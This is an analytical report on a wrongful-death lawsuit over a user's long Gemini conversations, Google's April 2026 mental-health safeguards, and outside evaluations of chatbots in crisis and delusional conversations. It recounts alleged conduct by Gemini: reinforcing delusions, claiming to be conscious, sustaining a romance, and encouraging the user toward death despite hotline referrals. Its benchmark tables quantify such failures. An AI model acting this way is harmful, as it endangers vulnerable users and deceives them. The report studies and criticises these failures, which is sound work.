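Google's claim that Gemini made referrals "many times" is not established. With a couple of referrals in the last conversation and "multiple" over the whole period, the total could be five or six, or a large number. Google has the logs and could have given a figure.

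However many referrals Gavalas received, they did not necessarily interrupt the fiction. A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next, particularly if the user asks it to and the conversation already includes weeks of romance. Separate software can also detect a worrying message and display a crisis card on the screen while the model stays in character. Google did not specify in its statement which kind of referral Gavalas received. If some were cards, they might be missing from a printed log of the text, which could explain part of the disagreement over the number of referrals.

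The timing of the referrals also affects how much they could have helped. On the last day, Gemini wrote that there would be "no more detours" about two hours before the chat stopped. The Journal's wording suggests that the referrals came after this message, when Gemini had already spent a long time encouraging him. A hotline number would have had to counteract all of that encouragement, and would have done even less if Gemini resumed it straight afterwards, as the family's account implies.

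Repeated referrals can count for or against Google. They are evidence that a safeguard was working, and no chatbot can make a user call a hotline. But each referral also means that Gemini, or software attached to it, had detected that Gavalas might be in danger. The more referrals there were, the harder it is to explain why the conversation was allowed to continue as before.

### The 38 flags and human review

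The complaint alleges 38 flags, which according to Chow were responses to messages about self-harm and violence. International Business Times UK also lists illegal activity. The Miami Herald reported that the account stayed open even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying and professing his love for the chatbot.

The same complaint states that "no self-harm detection was triggered", that no escalation controls came into effect and that no human ever intervened. This seems to conflict with the 38 flags, if some of them were for self-harm. The lawyers most likely mean detection that leads to action. Software can label a message as sensitive without sending it to a person or changing the chatbot's next reply. A company might want such labels for its statistics, or to keep certain messages out of its training data.

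Posts on Google's developer forums hint that some of the 38 flags in the complaint may have been false alarms. In *Gemini conversation records turn into "a sensitive query"*, a user complains that this label had replaced the record of harmless chats about how to use NotebookLM, another Google product. *Critical System Bug* describes the same label on almost all of one user's prompts, including records for a disability pension application. If these labels are the same as the flags in the complaint, the count would be weaker evidence of what Google knew. But nobody has shown that they are the same, and two forum complaints can't establish how Google's systems work.

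Accounts of the allegation about human review differ. International Business Times UK reports that the complaint alleges no human ever reviewed the exchanges. Edelson was more cautious, telling O'Brien it was not clear whether the most alarming conversations were ever flagged to Google's human reviewers. TechYes' *Google gemini ai wrongful death lawsuit* quotes the complaint as alleging that Gemini did not alert anyone "(at least outside the company)", which allows for an alert inside the company. The lawyers seem to know that no help reached Gavalas and that his account stayed open, but not whether anyone at Google read the messages.

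The answer could hurt Google whether or not anyone read the flagged conversations. If nobody did, dozens of flags were not enough to prompt a human review. If someone did and left the account alone, Google knew about the danger and did nothing effective about it.

The family wants the court to require Google to send crisis-level content to human reviewers and to shut conversations down automatically when the system flags self-harm. But reviewers would read some very private conversations, and an automatic shutdown could cut off a distressed person at a bad moment, or lock out people like the forum users if the flags are unreliable. Still, a company can act on a warning as well as record it. O'Brien describes a case in which OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a user in Canada for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered alerting the police. The user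 got around the ban with a second account and killed eight people months later, so a restriction alone might not have been enough in Gavalas's case either.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a complete log of the referrals, with the time and form of each. It would show whether "many times" is accurate and whether the referrals began before the last day. The form matters because Gavalas often spoke to Gemini aloud, and a card on a screen is easier to miss during a voice conversation than a spoken reply.

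A court would also need to see what followed each referral and each reminder that the story was fiction. If Gavalas always restarted the story, and Gemini resisted before giving in, Google's account of a determined role-player becomes more plausible. If Gemini returned to the romance unprompted, or within a message or two, the referrals look more like interruptions in a conversation the chatbot was leading. The family's 2,000 pages could probably show much of this.

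Only Google can explain the flags. Its records should show which messages triggered them, whether any reached an employee, and whether any changed what Gemini wrote next. It would also help to know whether Google required someone to act after a certain number of flags.

Google's 2026 help page describes notifying users of confirmed violations of its Prohibited Use Policy. If Google already did this in 2025, it would be fairly easy to check Gavalas's inbox for a notice. Finding one would show that Google had confirmed a violation. Finding none would suggest that the flags were never confirmed as violations, or that they had nothing to do with that policy.

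## The changes Google announced after the suit

On 7 April 2026, five weeks after Joel Gavalas sued, Google announced changes to how Gemini responds to people in a mental health crisis. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) described a simpler way to reach a hotline from the app, new funding for hotlines, and training meant to stop Gemini from reinforcing false beliefs. Megan Jones Bell is Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health, and Laurie Richardson is its vice president for trust and safety.

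The training on false beliefs is the part of the announcement most relevant to what allegedly happened to Jonathan Gavalas, but Google did not say when the training began or how well it works. The announcement also covered existing limits on companionship and on claims to be human, which Google described only for minors.

### New, redesigned and existing measures

Google wrote that its update included "some new changes", which implies that other parts were older. The Verge's *Gemini is making it faster for distressed users to reach mental health resources* called the update "really more of a redesign" and reported that Gemini already had a "Help is available" module that pointed users in a possible crisis to a hotline or text line. If the module existed in 2025, some of the crisis referrals Gavalas received may have been on-screen cards.

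Google had used crisis panels in other products before it brought the idea to Gemini. Its earlier post *More mental health resources for the moments you need them* describes panels in search results and under YouTube videos about eating disorders.

| Measure | Status in April 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Help is available" module | Redesigned | Google's wording and The Verge |
| One-touch hotline interface | New, though it builds on the module | Google's wording and The Verge |
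| Hotline option that lasts for the rest of the conversation | Apparently new | Google presents it as part of the new interface |
| Replies that encourage users to seek help | Undated | Google uses the present tense |
| Training not to reinforce false beliefs | Undated | Google writes that it "has" trained the model |
| Training to recognise an acute crisis | Already under way | Google writes that it has "been training" the model |
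| Persona protections and other limits for minors | Already existing | Google calls them "existing" |
| $30 million for hotlines | New | Google announced it that day |
| ReflexAI partnership | Expanded | Google's wording |

Of the changes Google announced, only an interface and some funding are clearly new. The changes to what Gemini writes are undated, so they may have started before the lawsuit, or even before Gavalas died.

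### What a user in crisis would see

When an adult tells Gemini that they want to die, Google's system must first recognise the message as a sign of a possible crisis. Google did not explain whether the language model or separate software makes this judgement. Christy Abizaid, another Google vice president, described some of the company's checks in a speech in Dublin on 11 March. According to Abizaid, in *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*, some of them assess whether a query might violate Google's policies and then trigger "either a block or a safer response". The crisis interface may depend on a similar check.

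If the system detects a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, the user should see a card with options for calling, texting or chatting with a hotline or visiting its website. If it detects only that the user may need mental health information, they should see the redesigned module. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the module as intended for conversations without signs of an immediate crisis. The system therefore has to judge how serious the situation is as well as notice it. Someone who hides how bad they feel might get the general module when they need the hotline card.

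Gemini keeps replying after the card appears, and Google says it designs those replies to encourage people to seek help. Google also says the hotline option will "remain clearly available" for the rest of the conversation once the interface "is activated". Reporters interpreted this promise differently. 9to5Google's *Google updates Gemini to improve mental health responses* says the card stays visible once activated, while Tolomia says it stays after the user engages with it. If Tolomia is right, the card might disappear for a user who ignores it. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* notes that Google's picture of the card includes an option to dismiss it.

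Google's promise applies only within a single conversation, so someone who opens a new chat presumably won't see a card until the system detects a crisis again. Google also did not mention Gemini Live, the voice mode, where users could easily miss a card.

The user has to decide whether to contact the hotline. Google did not announce alerts to relatives, account limits or review by an employee, which the family's lawyers want.

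The hotline card appears only for a crisis "related to suicide or self-harm", so it might not have appeared before Gavalas's armed trip on 29 September. Google says Gemini should avoid validating "harmful behaviors", which could include violence, but it announced no separate response for a user who seems to be planning to hurt others.

### Training against false beliefs

Google wrote that it had trained Gemini "not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs" and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". If a user says that federal agents are following him, Gemini should presumably acknowledge that he is frightened without confirming that the agents exist. In the exchange about the licence plate, Gemini allegedly reinforced a false belief instead.

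Google had probably started working on a related problem, sycophancy, before the suit. Abizaid said in her speech that the company's evaluations showed Gemini 3 was less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users or agree with them, and Gemini 3 was already available when Joel Gavalas sued. A model that agrees less readily should be less likely to endorse a delusion, although it could become less sycophantic in general without improving much in how it responds to delusions.

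The wording also seems to imply that a delusion starts with the user, but the family alleges that many of Jonathan Gavalas's false beliefs came from Gemini. A model could learn not to endorse users' delusions and still invent a story that a vulnerable user comes to believe. The training might make Gemini correct the user once they treated the story as fact, but Gemini would then have to contradict its own earlier messages.

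Role-play makes this harder, and Google did not mention it. A novelist who asks Gemini to play a captive AI does not need a correction in every reply, but a user who asks for the same story and gradually stops regarding it as fiction does. The two conversations could look almost identical for a long time, and the user in danger might never state a false belief in an easily recognisable way. Gavalas allegedly asked Gemini during a role-play whether it was real and got the wrong answer, so the most useful detail Google could have added is what Gemini now does when a user asks that question.

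Google published no measurements with the announcement. It did not report how often Gemini misses a crisis, how often it shows the card unnecessarily, or whether its replies get worse over a long conversation.

### Protections for minors and the gap for adults

Google's persona protections are meant to stop Gemini from acting like a companion to minors, claiming to be human, or claiming human attributes. Jones Bell and Richardson also listed protections meant to prevent emotional dependence by avoiding language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs", and others meant to stop Gemini from encouraging bullying and harassment.

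Mashable's *Google: Teens can't treat Gemini like a friend* (2026) reported that Google was sharing these details for the first time, but Abizaid had disclosed more in Dublin four weeks earlier. She said the protections for younger users prohibit explicit claims of sentience, simulated romantic relationships, flirtatious innuendo and role-play as harmful characters.

Abizaid's mention of sentience matters because a rule against claiming to be human might not have covered the Gavalas conversations. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that it was a conscious AI, not that it was a person. If he had been under 18, Abizaid's version of the rule would have prohibited both that claim and the romance.

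A 2025 review by the advocacy group Common Sense Media offers some support for Google's statement that the protections already existed. The review, *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters*, found that Gemini's versions for children and teenagers both clearly told users that Gemini was a computer and not a friend, and would not pretend to be someone else.

Adults do not appear to have equivalent protections. A July 2026 copy of a Google help page for parents separates the filters that apply to everyone, which cover material such as violence, sexually explicit content and harassment, from "added" filters for minors. The added filters are meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person, claiming to have human emotions or playing a harmful character. Google's description of them as "added" suggests that the general filters do not already do this. The added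 filters apply only to minors who are signed in to a Google account.

Google has not publicly promised adults that Gemini won't act as a romantic partner or claim to be sentient. The unpublished persona guidelines that Google mentioned in 2024 might still limit what Gemini says about itself to anyone, and the training on false beliefs might make it less likely to claim to be conscious.

Some news coverage made the protections sound broader or newer than they were. CTV News' *Google adds Gemini crisis features amid lawsuit over user's suicide* reported that Google had trained Gemini not to act as a human-like companion, without mentioning that this applied to minors. EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features* said that Google would update its safeguards to protect minors, although Google had said they were already in place.

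According to CTV, the suit asks the court to ban AI systems from presenting themselves as sentient, to make Gemini end conversations about self-harm, and to require referrals to crisis services when users express suicidal thoughts. The April update goes furthest on referrals, but Gemini already made them. Readers of the CTV report could easily mistake this change for Google granting one of the family's main requests. Google's rule against claims of sentience applies only to minors, and the company has rejected ending conversations about self-harm.

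Many adults enjoy romantic fiction and know what it is, which is a reasonable argument for treating them differently. It is a weaker argument for letting a chatbot claim to be conscious when an adult sincerely asks. Google could prohibit such claims and still allow romantic role-play, much as an actor can play a part and still answer honestly when asked if they are acting.

### Money for hotlines and ReflexAI

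Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, pledged $30 million over three years to help hotlines around the world serve more people. Google did not name the hotlines it would fund. The funding complements the new card, because referring more people to a hotline is of limited use if nobody is free to answer. It does not change what Gemini writes before or after the referral.

Google also expanded its partnership with ReflexAI, a company that uses AI simulations to train people for difficult conversations. The partnership includes $4 million in direct funding and the use of Gemini in ReflexAI's training products. Google employees working without charge as Google.org Fellows will help develop Prepare, a platform on which staff and volunteers practise crisis conversations with a simulated person. The priority partners include two education organisations, Erika's Lighthouse and Educators Thriving.

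Google's wording doesn't make clear whether the $4 million is part of the $30 million, so the total is either $30 million or $34 million. Tolomia describes the $4 million as one of the initiatives the larger sum pays for, while CTV News lists the amounts separately.

In June, Google announced that it was investing over $50 million in digital wellbeing, including work on social isolation among young people (Sood, 2026, *Android 17 makes it easier for parents to manage their kids' screen time*).

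### Experts' criticism and Google's answer

The public radio station KQED asked two academics about the update on the day Google announced it. One of them, Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford, said in *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* that the guardrails were obviously necessary but that companies could have anticipated some of the harms. She blamed chatbots' built-in agreeableness and their tendency to get people to believe untrue things. She also said that companies often don't consult the many people who study these problems.

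Google's own documents support King's point about foresight. By 2024 the company had written that Gemini might seem to have emotions such as love. Her complaint about consultation was about the industry as a whole and is harder to apply to Google, which says it developed the module with clinical experts and employs a clinical director. But Google has only partly answered her complaint, because it has not said who the outside experts were or whether it followed their advice.

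Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, wanted proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines. He asked who is "actually making the decision when the crisis pops up," and how. This is probably the most useful criticism of the update, because each of its safeguards depends on that decision. A guideline is clinically validated if researchers have tested it and found that it helps patients or identifies them accurately. Google claimed to have met only a lower standard, consulting clinicians about the design.

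KQED's report includes no reply from Google to either academic. Later in April, Jones Bell told the health news site STAT why Gemini keeps talking to people in crisis. In STAT's *Google clinical director says AI can be a 'bridge'*, she said it can seem "like shutting something down is a way of preventing harm", but argued that making the product safer and strengthening the "bridge to support" would help more people. HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that Google believes ending conversations "could do more harm than good". Gemini is supposed to encourage the user repeatedly to seek outside help, sometimes with phrases such as "I'm here to listen".

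This directly conflicts with the hard shutdown the family's lawyers want. Jones Bell has a good point about people who are isolated or who might take a sudden refusal as a rejection. The choice could affect people who use AI for mental health or therapy. According to EMARKETER, they make up 22% of all people who use AI for health information, and 38% of those in Generation Z.

However, her argument holds only if the replies after the referral are safe. Gemini reportedly gave Gavalas a hotline number but also encouraged him to die. Ending that conversation might have been risky, but continuing it was plainly dangerous if the quotations are accurate. Google could also have chosen, for example, to have Gemini end the role-play permanently but keep talking to the user as an ordinary assistant. The April announcement did not include a rule like that.

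### Whether the suit caused the changes

Google did not mention the Gavalas suit in its announcement, as Engadget and KQED noted. The timing still suggests a connection, because Google promised to keep improving its safeguards on the day Joel Gavalas sued and announced the changes 34 days later. The items on crisis referrals and false beliefs also correspond to two of the suit's main allegations. Aguilar (2026), the STAT reporter who interviewed Jones Bell, called the update "a response, of sorts" to calls for Google to take more responsibility for its products' effects on mental health.

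The history of the safeguards suggests that the suit was not their only cause. Google already had the module and the protections for minors before the suit. In January, more than a month before the suit, Android Authority's *Love Gemini?* (2026) reported on unfinished code in the Google app for a reminder to take a break after long use. The reminder, which users could not yet see, described Gemini as an "AI that isn't human". Google was therefore already considering how to discourage emotional attachment to Gemini.

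Tech Brew's *Google Gemini beefs up mental health support* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it had improved how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, including by training it to "avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs". Google announced something very similar in April. OpenAI was facing lawsuits of its own, so the Gavalas case may have been one part of a wider pressure on the industry. Engadget reports that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, had also opened an investigation into companion chatbots in 2025.

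California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, gave companies another reason to act. According to a summary in the California State Assembly's *AB 1988*, an analysis of a later bill, a company may not offer a companion chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB243* also requires a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if users could otherwise be misled.

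It is unsettled whether Gemini counts as a companion chatbot under this law. If it does, the law required crisis referrals even without a lawsuit, and Google would have to publish its protocol, which would answer part of Hayes-Mota's question. But the summarised duties do not include recognising delusions or declining to reinforce them, so the law probably doesn't explain that part of the update.

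Experts cited by KQED thought court rulings were the most effective pressure on technology companies because there was no federal regulation. No court had ruled on the Gavalas claims by April, but in March a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent in a social media addiction case. YouTube belongs to Google's parent company, so its executives had a recent reason to take claims about product design seriously.

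The suit probably affected when Google made the announcement and what it emphasised, but the evidence does not show that Google built any particular safeguard because of it. Five weeks is enough time to redesign a card, but it is a short time to train a model, test it and consult clinicians, so some of the work probably began earlier. Google's internal plans and the dates of its training work would settle this.

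### Changes between May and December 2026

Google does not appear to have announced another major safeguard for adults in crisis after April. Most of the later reports concern children, and several describe features that Google had not released.

*Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer* (Oberoi, 2 November 2026) reported on code for daily time limits on supervised accounts, which parents manage. Parents could already turn Gemini on or off through Google's Family Link app, but they had no option in between. A child who reached the limit would see a screen showing when Gemini would be available again. It was unclear whether the limit would also apply to Gemini in other apps, such as Google Messages.

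Four days later, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) described code for a more significant change. The code includes a message telling the child that a parent will receive a notification "if Gemini detects chats related to hurting yourself". Gemini could not report such chats to parents at the time. The notification would be the first safeguard described here to involve another person without the user having to ask for help.

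Like the hotline card, the alert relies on Gemini to recognise the danger. Schenck and AssembleDebug suggested that warning children about the alert might stop them from talking about self-harm at all. Hiding it would be worse in other ways, since children would be confiding in something that secretly reported to their parents. Companies often test code they never release, so neither feature is certain to reach users.

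The reports appeared in the same week as the *Emma* suit over a 13-year-old girl's use of Google's AI Mode. EdTech Law Center, which represents her, alleges that Google sent no alerts to her parents or school. It also alleges that Google withholds students' chat records from parents and schools, although people with consumer accounts can see their own. The planned alert would address the complaint about missing alerts only if Google extended it to AI Mode and to school accounts.

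The conversations her lawyers describe began in December 2025 and had reached thousands of messages a month by March 2026, before Google announced the April update, so her case does not test that update. The suit may still help establish whether California's companion chatbot law covers products based on Gemini.

California legislators were also considering another bill with stricter rules. The California State Assembly's analysis of it, *SB 1119*, records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators changed requirements the coalition considered too prescriptive. TechNet, a technology trade group, was concerned that the bill overlapped with SB 243.

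Protections for minors also depend on Google knowing which users are minors. In September, BNN Bloomberg's *Google to begin using age assurance tech to identify underage accounts* (2026) reported that the company was bringing to Canada a system that uses AI to detect underage users. If Google applies the results to Gemini, the system could extend the persona protections to teenagers who gave a false age, but it would not help an adult in Gavalas's position.

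OpenAI offers adults two safeguards that Google apparently does not. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that involves someone the user trusts, and says that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use. Google had code for break reminders in January, but there is no clear evidence that it has released them. Either safeguard could help someone who exchanges hundreds of messages a day with a chatbot. However, Gavalas allegedly came to believe that his father was a spy, and a user who believed this of his family might not name anyone as a contact.

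## What outside tests of Gemini found

In outside tests, newer Gemini models have handled single messages about suicide fairly well but long conversations with a delusional user badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Jonathan Gavalas used, did poorly at both. None of the testers recreated his weeks of conversation with voice and memory available.

### The evaluation Google cited

Google's March statement linked to an outside evaluation in which, according to Angelo, Gemini 3 was the only model to pass all the critical tests. He did not name the evaluation, but it is almost certainly CARE, the Crisis Assessment and Response Evaluator, made by Rosebud, a company that sells an AI-powered journal. His description matches CARE, and Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports that every model except Gemini 3 failed at least one critical test in its early rounds.

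Rosebud built CARE after Adam Raine's death to find out which models were safe to use in its own product. That gave it a reason to want accurate results, but because it sells an emotional support product, it also benefits from a reputation for safety.

The test has five scenarios, each a single message. Some express a wish to die indirectly, and others ask for dangerous information while giving an innocent reason. Rosebud runs each scenario ten times, for a total of 50 replies per model. Another AI model scores the replies on whether they recognise the crisis, avoid harm and offer useful help. A reply with information someone could use for self-harm is a critical failure, even if it also gives a hotline number.

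Rosebud has kept adding models. In its results from late 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had no critical failures and a perfect score of 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model Gavalas used, had critical failures in 40% of its replies and scored 4.8. This poor result is part of the evaluation Google apparently cited, and it was probably already public in March, because Rosebud's early rounds covered the leading models of 2025.

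Later Gemini models did not match the perfect score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.8 Flash each failed critically in 20% of replies, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 10%. A model that always failed one of the five scenarios and always passed the others would fail in 20% of replies, so the two models with that rate may each have one consistent weakness.

Even a perfect score on 50 replies is limited evidence. If the replies were independent samples of how Gemini 3 responds to people in crisis, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. But the test repeated the same five messages ten times each, so it is even weaker evidence of how Gemini 3 would respond to other messages. Rosebud acknowledged in its *CARE Pilot Study Methodology*, which covers an earlier round of 22 models, that it had no clinical validation and had tested only single messages. It also describes its scenarios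 as far simpler than what models face every day.

### Tests with accounts set up as minors

In spring 2025, a journalist for The Atlantic opened a Gemini account for a fictitious 13-year-old. According to *Incident 1157* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Gemini produced sexual role-play for the account despite having added protections for minors. The Atlantic published the journalist's article on 14 July 2025, and Google reportedly added further protections afterwards. The test can show that the protections could fail, but a single account isn't enough to estimate how often they did.

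Common Sense Media got a different result two months later, when its staff tested the version of Gemini that Google gives to users aged 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), dated 5 September, reports that Gemini consistently refused to act as a companion or take part in romantic or sexual role-play. Google's changes after the Atlantic article may explain the difference, but the two sets of testers may also have prompted Gemini differently.

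The group still rated the product "High" risk, largely because of how it handled mental health. Its testers held extended conversations on 13 topics, including psychosis, self-harm and suicide. Gemini responded well to short messages that stated the problem openly. In longer conversations it failed to connect a series of symptoms unless the tester stated them explicitly.

One tester played a user who believed others could hear his thoughts. Gemini correctly called this a possible delusion and urged him to see a professional. When the tester replied that nothing was wrong with him, Gemini apologised and dropped the subject. Another tester played a user with signs of early psychosis who claimed to receive messages about the future, and Gemini called this a "unique and profound ability". When a tester sent a suicidal message, Gemini responded with a hotline number, but later in the same chat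 it gave the tester hazardous information.

These examples resemble the Gavalas allegations, in which Gemini made crisis referrals and then returned to the story. Common Sense Media published selected excerpts without failure rates and did not name the underlying model. It also campaigns against under-18s using chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

Gavalas was an adult, so he would not have used this version. But the group concluded that it was essentially the adult app with extra filters, and the adult app is unlikely to have been better at recognising psychosis without them. The assessment came out nearly four weeks before he died, so Google had a public warning that Gemini could miss delusions in longer conversations, although it was about teenagers. The refusals also show that Google was able to make Gemini turn down romantic role-play.

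### Replies to single messages about suicide

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the newest Gemini model in these tests and appears to have been released after Google's April announcement. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested it and seven other models on about 3,200 real social media posts about suicide and self-harm, presented one at a time. Another AI model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, including ignoring what the person had said, giving inaccurate information and agreeing uncritically.

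At least one fault appeared in 17.8% of Gemini's replies to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and in 13.4% and 16.9% of its replies to two other collections of posts. The researchers counted any reply with a fault as risky, so these figures do not measure how often Gemini gave dangerous advice. Gemini had the lowest rate of the eight models on two of the three collections, though most of its competitors were small or old. It refused to engage with about 1% of posts or fewer.

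The researchers then gave the models a protocol they had developed with clinicians. It explained how to judge the urgency of a post, when to ask about the person's safety and when to mention a hotline. Gemini's fault rate on the Reddit posts fell to 2.2%. On the smallest collection, from X, the protocol made almost no difference until the researchers also told the model that the post was about self-harm. The rate then fell to 2.1%.

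Much of the remaining risk in a recent Gemini model therefore seems fixable with better instructions, which are easy for a developer to add. Google may already include similar instructions in the Gemini app, but the study would not show this because Goel and colleagues tested the underlying model with their own instructions.

*Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, an earlier comparison by Sentio, examines what six chatbots from 2025, including Gemini, offer someone at risk. The chatbots told the user to seek help much more often than they gave specific resources such as hotline numbers. Gemini did relatively well on specific resources, behind DeepSeek and Claude. It was also one of four chatbots that rarely invited the user to keep talking. Google now presents such invitations as an important part of its approach, but Sentio treats their safety as an open question.

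### Delusions and longer conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), the test closest to the Gavalas case, uses real conversations with people who became delusional. The conversations come from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. Most of the original chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers cut the chats into extracts of up to 20 messages and gave each model an extract, stopping at one of the user's messages. They recorded the model's reply, then discarded it and continued with the original transcript, so the tested model never influenced what came next. Another AI model judged whether each reply showed the behaviour under test, using a method that had agreed with human coders about 78% of the time.

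The table shows how often three of the models displayed seven of the 16 behaviours. High rates are bad in the first five rows and good in the last two.

| Behaviour | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 59.8% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Misrepresents its own sentience | 56.3% | 50.2% | 13.9% |
| Expresses romantic interest | 58.2% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
| Facilitates violence | 13.2% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
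| Facilitates self-harm | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourages violence | 10.3% | 14.9% | 51.0% |
| Discourages self-harm | 25.4% | 37.4% | 70.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits Google's claim that its newer models are less sycophantic. But its replies were no less romantic and nearly as likely to misrepresent its sentience. Progress was also uneven across Google's models. The newer but smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies.

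Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had higher rates than Gemini 2.5 Pro of all five harmful behaviours in the table. But GPT-5.4's results show that a developer could do far better than either model by 2026.

These percentages measure how often a new model would continue a conversation that had already gone wrong, not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because Moore and colleagues chose extracts in which the original chatbot had shown it. The self-harm figures also rest on few cases. The 3.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about six replies out of roughly 200, from the chats of five people. Google and OpenAI both helped fund the work, which makes a bias against Google less likely.

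*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models take to detect that something is wrong. In November and December 2025, the researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The invented user was isolated and short of sleep, and he moved gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some about the AI itself. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a scale from naive engagement to a stable understanding that the user might be ill.

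Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never got beyond naive engagement. As the user got worse, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered more psychological interpretation, but it never treated his state as a clinical problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro first did so on day 26 and didn't advise him to stop or limit his use of the chatbot until day 29. Claude Haiku 4.5 had done both by day 3, which the researchers considered premature. Each model had only one conversation, so a second run could have gone differently, but chance alone probably doesn't explain why two Gemini models failed for 30 days in a row.

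A third study, *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), shows most clearly why Google's choice of evaluation matters. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with an escalating delusional conversation, sending worrying messages at the start, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety.

The fictional user believed the world was a computer simulation. Nicholls told Futurism that the user in *Hammer of Witches* began with something closer to curiosity about harmless ideas, which the chatbot then encouraged. According to 404 Media, the failures the researchers looked for included returning the user's romantic feelings.

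Gemini 3 Pro fell into the high-risk, low-safety group with GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, which all tended to get worse as the conversation grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were in the safer group, which gave stronger safety responses to the same material. Futurism identifies the Google model as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model with the perfect CARE score. The same model could therefore respond perfectly to five isolated messages and still be among the riskier ones in a long delusional conversation.

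These weaknesses were common across the industry when Gavalas was using Gemini. In September 2025, *The Psychogenic Machine* reported tests of eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 128 simulated conversations of 12 turns each. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only 37% of the turns that called for one. This average covers all eight models and does not show Gemini's own rate.

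There is less evidence on how the newest Gemini models behave over many turns. In June 2026 a member of Google's developer forum posted *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, which tested eight models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Seven of the eight accepted the role of a user's only support in a crisis. The evaluation is one person's self-published work with 14 short scenarios, so it deserves little weight.

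### What single-message tests miss

A single-message test measures how a safeguard performs at the start of a conversation. A safeguard that rarely fails such a test can still fail many times over weeks of use.

Suppose that a safeguard works 99% of the time, that each failure is independent of the others, and that a user sends 300 messages that call for it. The user should expect about three failures and has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one.

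But failures in a conversation are probably not independent. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1% but rises to 20% after the first failure, because the bad reply is now part of the conversation. The chance of at least one failure is still 95%, but the expected number rises from three to about 42. A tester who started a new chat for every message would still measure a 99% success rate.

Failures could also cluster in a few people's conversations. If the safeguard failed all 300 times for one user in 100 and never failed for the rest, its average success rate would again be 99%.

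Moore and colleagues found some direct evidence that the length of a conversation affects how a model responds to self-harm. When they added 350 earlier messages to the conversations, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, up from 30.0%. They did not run this experiment on Gemini, and Nicholls found that some models become more careful as warning signs accumulate, so the effect of length has to be measured separately for each model.

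A delusion can also change how a model treats distress. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of simulated conversations with six models, none of them Gemini. The user was equally distressed in both conversations of each pair, but in one the distress was part of a delusion. The models noticed distress about as often in both, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help in the delusional version.

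This matters for the Gavalas case because the messages about his death were allegedly part of a story about joining the chatbot. A model could pass every test that uses plain statements about suicide and still fail to act on a message like that. Asking the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not solve the problem, but asking them to check for delusions and plan how to respond produced better results.

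Single-message tests are still useful for finding basic failures, such as the dangerous information Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave on CARE. Passing such a test is much less informative, because a model may still fail in a long conversation.

Memory and voice are harder to assess from the existing tests. Moore and colleagues did not use a memory system, and the academic tests of Gemini relied on written messages. Some evidence about memory comes from ChatGPT. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) found that when its health advice was unsafe, the user had usually disclosed the relevant danger beforehand, sometimes in an earlier conversation. ChatGPT used this history to personalise its replies but did not become more cautious. If Gemini's memory worked similarly in 2025, it could have continued the romance from one chat to the next without taking earlier warning signs into account.

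Most researchers test models through the developer interface, which leaves out parts of the consumer app. Kirgis and colleagues make this point in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares ChatGPT's app with its developer interface. For Gemini, such tests cannot show whether the hotline card from April appears when it should, or whether the app's filters would have blocked a bad reply.

Google could run a more relevant test itself. It has the Gavalas conversations and could replay them to its current models, as Moore and colleagues did with other people's chats. It could do this inside the app, with memory switched on, and publish how often Gemini now ends the fiction or gets the user help.

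## Google's arguments in court and the family's reply

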